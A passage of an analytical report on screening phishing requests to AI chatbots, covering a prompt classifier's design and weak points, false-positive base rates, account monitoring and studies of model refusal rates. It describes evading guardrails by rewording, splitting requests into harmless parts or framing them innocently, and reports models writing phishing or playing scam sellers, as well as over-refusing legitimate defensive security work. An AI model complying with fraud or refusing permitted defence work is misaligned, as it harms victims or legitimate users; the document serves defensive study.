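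Chen and colleagues cite $10.3 million in reported losses for 2025 from phishing that involved language models. This is about 0.2% of what older Americans alone reported losing to online fraud in 2024. The small share doesn't show that AI phishing hardly matters, because victims can report that AI was involved only if they know it, and a well-written email gives them no way to tell.

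## Whether providers can screen out phishing requests

A chatbot company sees a phisher's request before the email or page exists, so it could stop an attack earlier than any mail filter or blocklist. In the Arlington study, the guardrails of all four chatbots failed to stop such requests. Saha Roy and colleagues therefore built a classifier to screen each prompt before it reached the chatbot.

### How the classifier works

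The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 258 conversations that each led to a phishing website, with about nine prompts per conversation. They gave each conversation a different brand from a list of the brands phishers target most, so that the classifier wouldn't just learn a few brand names. Two coders then used a codebook to label all 2,392 prompts. For example, they counted a request to send a visitor's data elsewhere as phishing and a request to choose a font as benign. They labelled 1,255 prompts as phishing and 1,137 as benign, so nearly half the prompts in conversations that produced phishing sites looked harmless on their own.

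The researchers added prompts from 50 benign conversations, which raised the number of benign prompts to 1,534. They used 70% of the prompts to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, by training it further on labelled examples, and kept 30% for testing. They also tried five similar models, and all six labelled 93% or 94% of the test prompts correctly.

Saha Roy and colleagues recommend that a classifier read each new prompt together with all the earlier ones until it finds phishing or the conversation ends. Checking prompts one at a time misses attacks built from prompts that look harmless individually, and if the check waits until the conversation is over, the attacker already has the phishing page.

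For emails, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the 2,109 prompts that GPT-4 had derived from real phishing emails. The benign examples were another 2,109 prompts it had derived from the emails of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed.

| What the classifier judged | Who wrote the prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single website prompts | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 94% |
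| Growing website conversations | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 96% |
| Single website prompts | Claude | 93.5% |
| Single website prompts | Bard | 95.5% |
| Growing website conversations | Claude | 96% |
| Growing website conversations | Bard | 95% |
| Email prompts | GPT-4 | 94% |

### Weak points in the test

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a classifier labels correctly, and a false positive is a benign prompt that it flags as phishing. The email classifier had a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the prompts it flagged were phishing prompts, and a recall of 93%, meaning that it flagged 93% of the phishing prompts.

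The results for Claude and Bard show that the website classifier had learned more than the style of OpenAI's models. But language models wrote all the prompts in these tests, using the same general method, and nobody tried to get past the filter. A phisher whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If each rewording had an independent 7% chance of getting through, which is the email classifier's miss rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

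The 96% for growing conversations may also be too high. The researchers took prompts from all 258 phishing conversations for the single-prompt data, then tested the resulting classifier on some of the same conversations. They don't say whether they excluded the prompts in those test conversations from training. If they split the prompts at random, about 70% of the phishing prompts in this test were also in the training data. The preprint's breakdown by attack type doesn't help, because its figures for growing and finished conversations are identical, probably because of a copying error.

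The email test has a worse problem because its phishing prompts came largely from mail that impersonated banks and other companies, while its benign prompts came from messages between colleagues. A classifier could score well by learning to tell customer notices from office mail rather than to detect fraud. It might then flag a real bank's request for help with a card-expiry notice and pass a request for a fake message from a supervisor, the kind of email that drew the most clicks in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues. Ruling this out would have required including honest customer notices and fraudulent office mail in the test.

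The email results for Claude and Bard add little because the figures are inconsistent. The researchers report 96% accuracy on Bard's prompts, but their precision and recall figures imply about 91% on a test with 200 phishing and 200 benign prompts. For Claude, they report 92%, but the same calculation gives about 95%.

Chen and colleagues later tested the released classifier on messages from other datasets, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.63 on human-written messages, 0.42 on model-written ones, and almost 0 on phishing that a model had freely reworded. The Arlington team had built it to judge requests, not finished messages, so these scores don't measure how well it does its intended job. The drop after rewording is still a bad sign, because people will try to get past the filter.

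A newer filter has a similar weakness in its data. *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) used 70,015 prompts covering websites, email, text messages and phone calls, and reached up to 98.27% accuracy. But GPT-4o mini wrote the phishing prompts for everything except phone calls, while Grok wrote the legitimate ones, so the filter may have partly learned to recognise which model wrote a prompt.

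### How many flags would be right

The Arlington email test contained equal numbers of phishing and benign prompts. Phishing is presumably a tiny share of what people ask a chatbot, so a flag would be much more likely to be a false alarm in real use than in the test.

Take 100 phishing prompts and 100 benign ones. With a recall of 93%, the classifier flags 93 of the phishing prompts. With a precision of 95%, those 93 make up 95% of all its flags, so the number of false positives is

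93 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 4.9.

The false-positive rate is therefore about 4.9%. Now suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is phishing. This figure is an assumption, since Saha Roy and colleagues give no estimate of the true share. Out of a million prompts, the classifier would catch 930 of the 1,000 phishing prompts and wrongly flag about 48,900 of the 999,000 benign ones. The share of flags that are right would be

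930 ÷ (930 + 48,900) ≈ 1.9%.

If one in 100 prompts were phishing requests, instead of one in 1,000, about 16% of flags would be correct. At one in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in the test, for half of the flags to be correct. The GuardPhish filter has an accuracy of 98.27%, but if it misclassified phishing and harmless prompts at the same rate, only about 5% of its flags would be correct at one in 1,000.

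Checking a conversation again after each new prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. The precision and recall in that test imply a false-positive rate of about 4% per check. If errors were independent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 30% of innocent nine-prompt conversations at least once. The true figure would be lower because successive checks read mostly the same text, but it would still be above 4%.

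The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider handles flagged requests. Refusing 48,900 honest requests to stop 930 bad ones would drive customers away, but sending all flagged requests to a slower, more careful model might be practical. The classifier could work as a first filter, but the study didn't test a second stage.

People who defend against attacks are among those most likely to be affected by false alarms. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition and found that language models had refused 12.2% of the requests. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of comparable requests without them. Mishra and colleagues found the same problem when they used five open models to label their phishing prompts. The models wrongly flagged between 5% and 26% of the legitimate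 prompts, largely ones about recognising or preventing phishing.

Designers can reduce the amount of unsafe content that gets through by blocking more safe content, or the reverse. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that some blocked a great deal of safe content, others let more unsafe content through, and only a few balanced the two errors reasonably well. The models also had more trouble detecting harmful requests when the wording was disguised.

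### Whether a request reveals the harm

Better training data can't help if the request doesn't contain the information that separates phishing from honest mail. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that it usually doesn't. A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is near and ask them to open a link, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the page or attachment behind the link, which the chatbot isn't given. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails, which would also block marketing and other honest uses. They conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in mail scanners and blocklists.

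The argument is convincing for emails. Even Heiding and Lermen, who want stronger guardrails, accept that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical. Two of the Arlington researchers and a colleague found that commercial models blocked explicit requests but wrote tailored phishing emails when the task was presented as innocent (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, 2026).

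Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is harder to apply to websites. A request to copy a bank's login page and send the passwords to an unrelated address contains most of the evidence that an email request lacks. Some people have honest reasons to ask, such as security trainers and developers who work for the bank, but they are far fewer than the people who need help with an email, so refusing turns away fewer legitimate users. A phisher can still ask for the design and the form separately and add the brand himself. The coders found 1,255 prompts that gave the phishing away and 1,137 in the same conversations that didn't. A provider has a fair chance of catching someone who asks for the whole page, but a much smaller chance if they ask only for the harmless parts.

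The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer have limits too. A mail scanner that reads an email's text has the same problem as the chatbot, because the text may be ordinary. The commercial filter in Braunschweig flagged almost none of the test emails. Nine of the ten detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on model-written messages than on human-written ones. The score of one mail filter, SpamAssassin, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The two sets of messages came from different datasets, which may explain some of the gap.

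In July 2026, the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* recorded a campaign in which attackers got past AI-based mail filters by adding harmless text. The campaign shows that attackers also adapt to filters at the receiving end. It doesn't show that scanners are failing in general, because a million emails is a small number compared with the billions of phishing emails that Microsoft detects in a quarter.

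Unlike a chatbot, scanners can check the sender and the link. The case for stopping phishing after a chatbot has produced it is therefore strongest for tools that examine where a link leads. In the Arlington blocklist test, there was no clear sign that chatbot-made pages were harder for such tools to detect. Heiding and Lermen would go further and let recipients verify a sender's identity cryptographically, which doesn't depend on the email's wording.

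Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is useful and make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, raised a different objection, that a company has good reason not to help with fraud even if the fraudster could get the same help elsewhere. That is a sound reason for a provider to refuse obvious requests, but it doesn't mean that refusing will reduce phishing.

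### Watching accounts

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can look at more than one conversation, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a notable potential advantage of closed models. An account may have made hundreds of requests, and an investigator can sometimes match them to a past attack. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some criminals.

Looking at an account's recent prompts together could help a provider tell phishers from honest users. Suppose a provider investigates an account only when the email classifier has flagged at least 10 of its last 20 prompts. If false alarms occurred at random at the 4.9% rate, an honest user would reach that threshold about once in 100 million sets of 20 prompts. A phisher whose 20 prompts all asked for phishing emails would almost certainly reach it. Repeated attempts to reword a blocked request would also be grounds for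 suspicion.

In practice, however, false alarms tend to recur for the same users. Someone who writes customer notices for a bank might set off the filter every day, and so might a company that runs phishing drills for its staff. A human investigator could probably clear them by looking at the whole account, but this takes time and means reading customers' conversations. A phisher can also spread requests over several accounts, or make too few to show a pattern.

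Providers monitor accounts, but Heiding and Lermen describe the efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary and inconsistent. They suggest requiring monitoring by law and possibly holding companies liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that companies published too little for outsiders to judge how well monitoring worked. The number of closed accounts isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't show how many phishers went unnoticed or opened new accounts.

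### How often later chatbots refuse

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists several protections that developers build around their models, including training to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning before it replies. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models in July 2026 and found that the cost of reliably defeating these protections varied more than a hundredfold between them. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Providers may guard less closely against phishing, which is less dangerous and harder to tell from honest work.

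In 2025, Heiding and Lermen tested whether six models would write phishing messages aimed at older people. They sent each model ten requests of each of four kinds, 240 in total. Claude and GPT-5 complied least. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with at least 70% of the requests of one or more kinds.

With only ten requests of each kind, an observed rate of 70% could reflect a true rate of about 40% to 90%. Another language model judged the answers. One kind of request didn't state any criminal purpose, so it may have contained no warning sign for a model to detect. The results still show that some leading chatbots were easy to use for phishing two years after the Arlington study, and that others had become noticeably harder to use for it.

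Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten current models on a related fraud. Squire told each model to play a seller who offers free furniture online and collects a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions never called it a scam, and Squire used no jailbreak. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. In 61% of 1,200 conversations, the buyer, played by the same model as the seller, paid in advance.

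Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times. An earlier Grok had been among the more compliant models in Heiding and Lermen's test, and FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 the easiest of its four to break. So how safe a chatbot looks depends heavily on the version and the task. Counting refusals also misses some safe responses. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of its 120 conversations, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which removed the danger.

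Grok's perfect record shows that a model could recognise this scam from the instructions alone, although Narayanan and Kapoor's argument might suggest otherwise. But Squire didn't include any honest sellers, so the test can't show how many of them Grok would have turned away. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measured both how often models helped with risky requests and how often they refused legitimate ones, using security tasks that can serve attackers or defenders. Five of the ten models refused every risky request, but those five helped with only 38% to 72% of the legitimate ones.

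The three open models in that test hardly refused any requests. Mishra and colleagues found something similar for phishing when they ran eight open models offline. The models recognised up to 96% of phishing prompts when asked to classify them, yet often wrote the material when asked for it, with attackers succeeding up to 98.5% of the time for phone scams. A separate filter could block requests that a model can recognise as phishing but doesn't refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring misuse, and such a host could also install a filter. But a phisher who runs an open model on his own computer can leave the filter out, and no outside host monitors his use.
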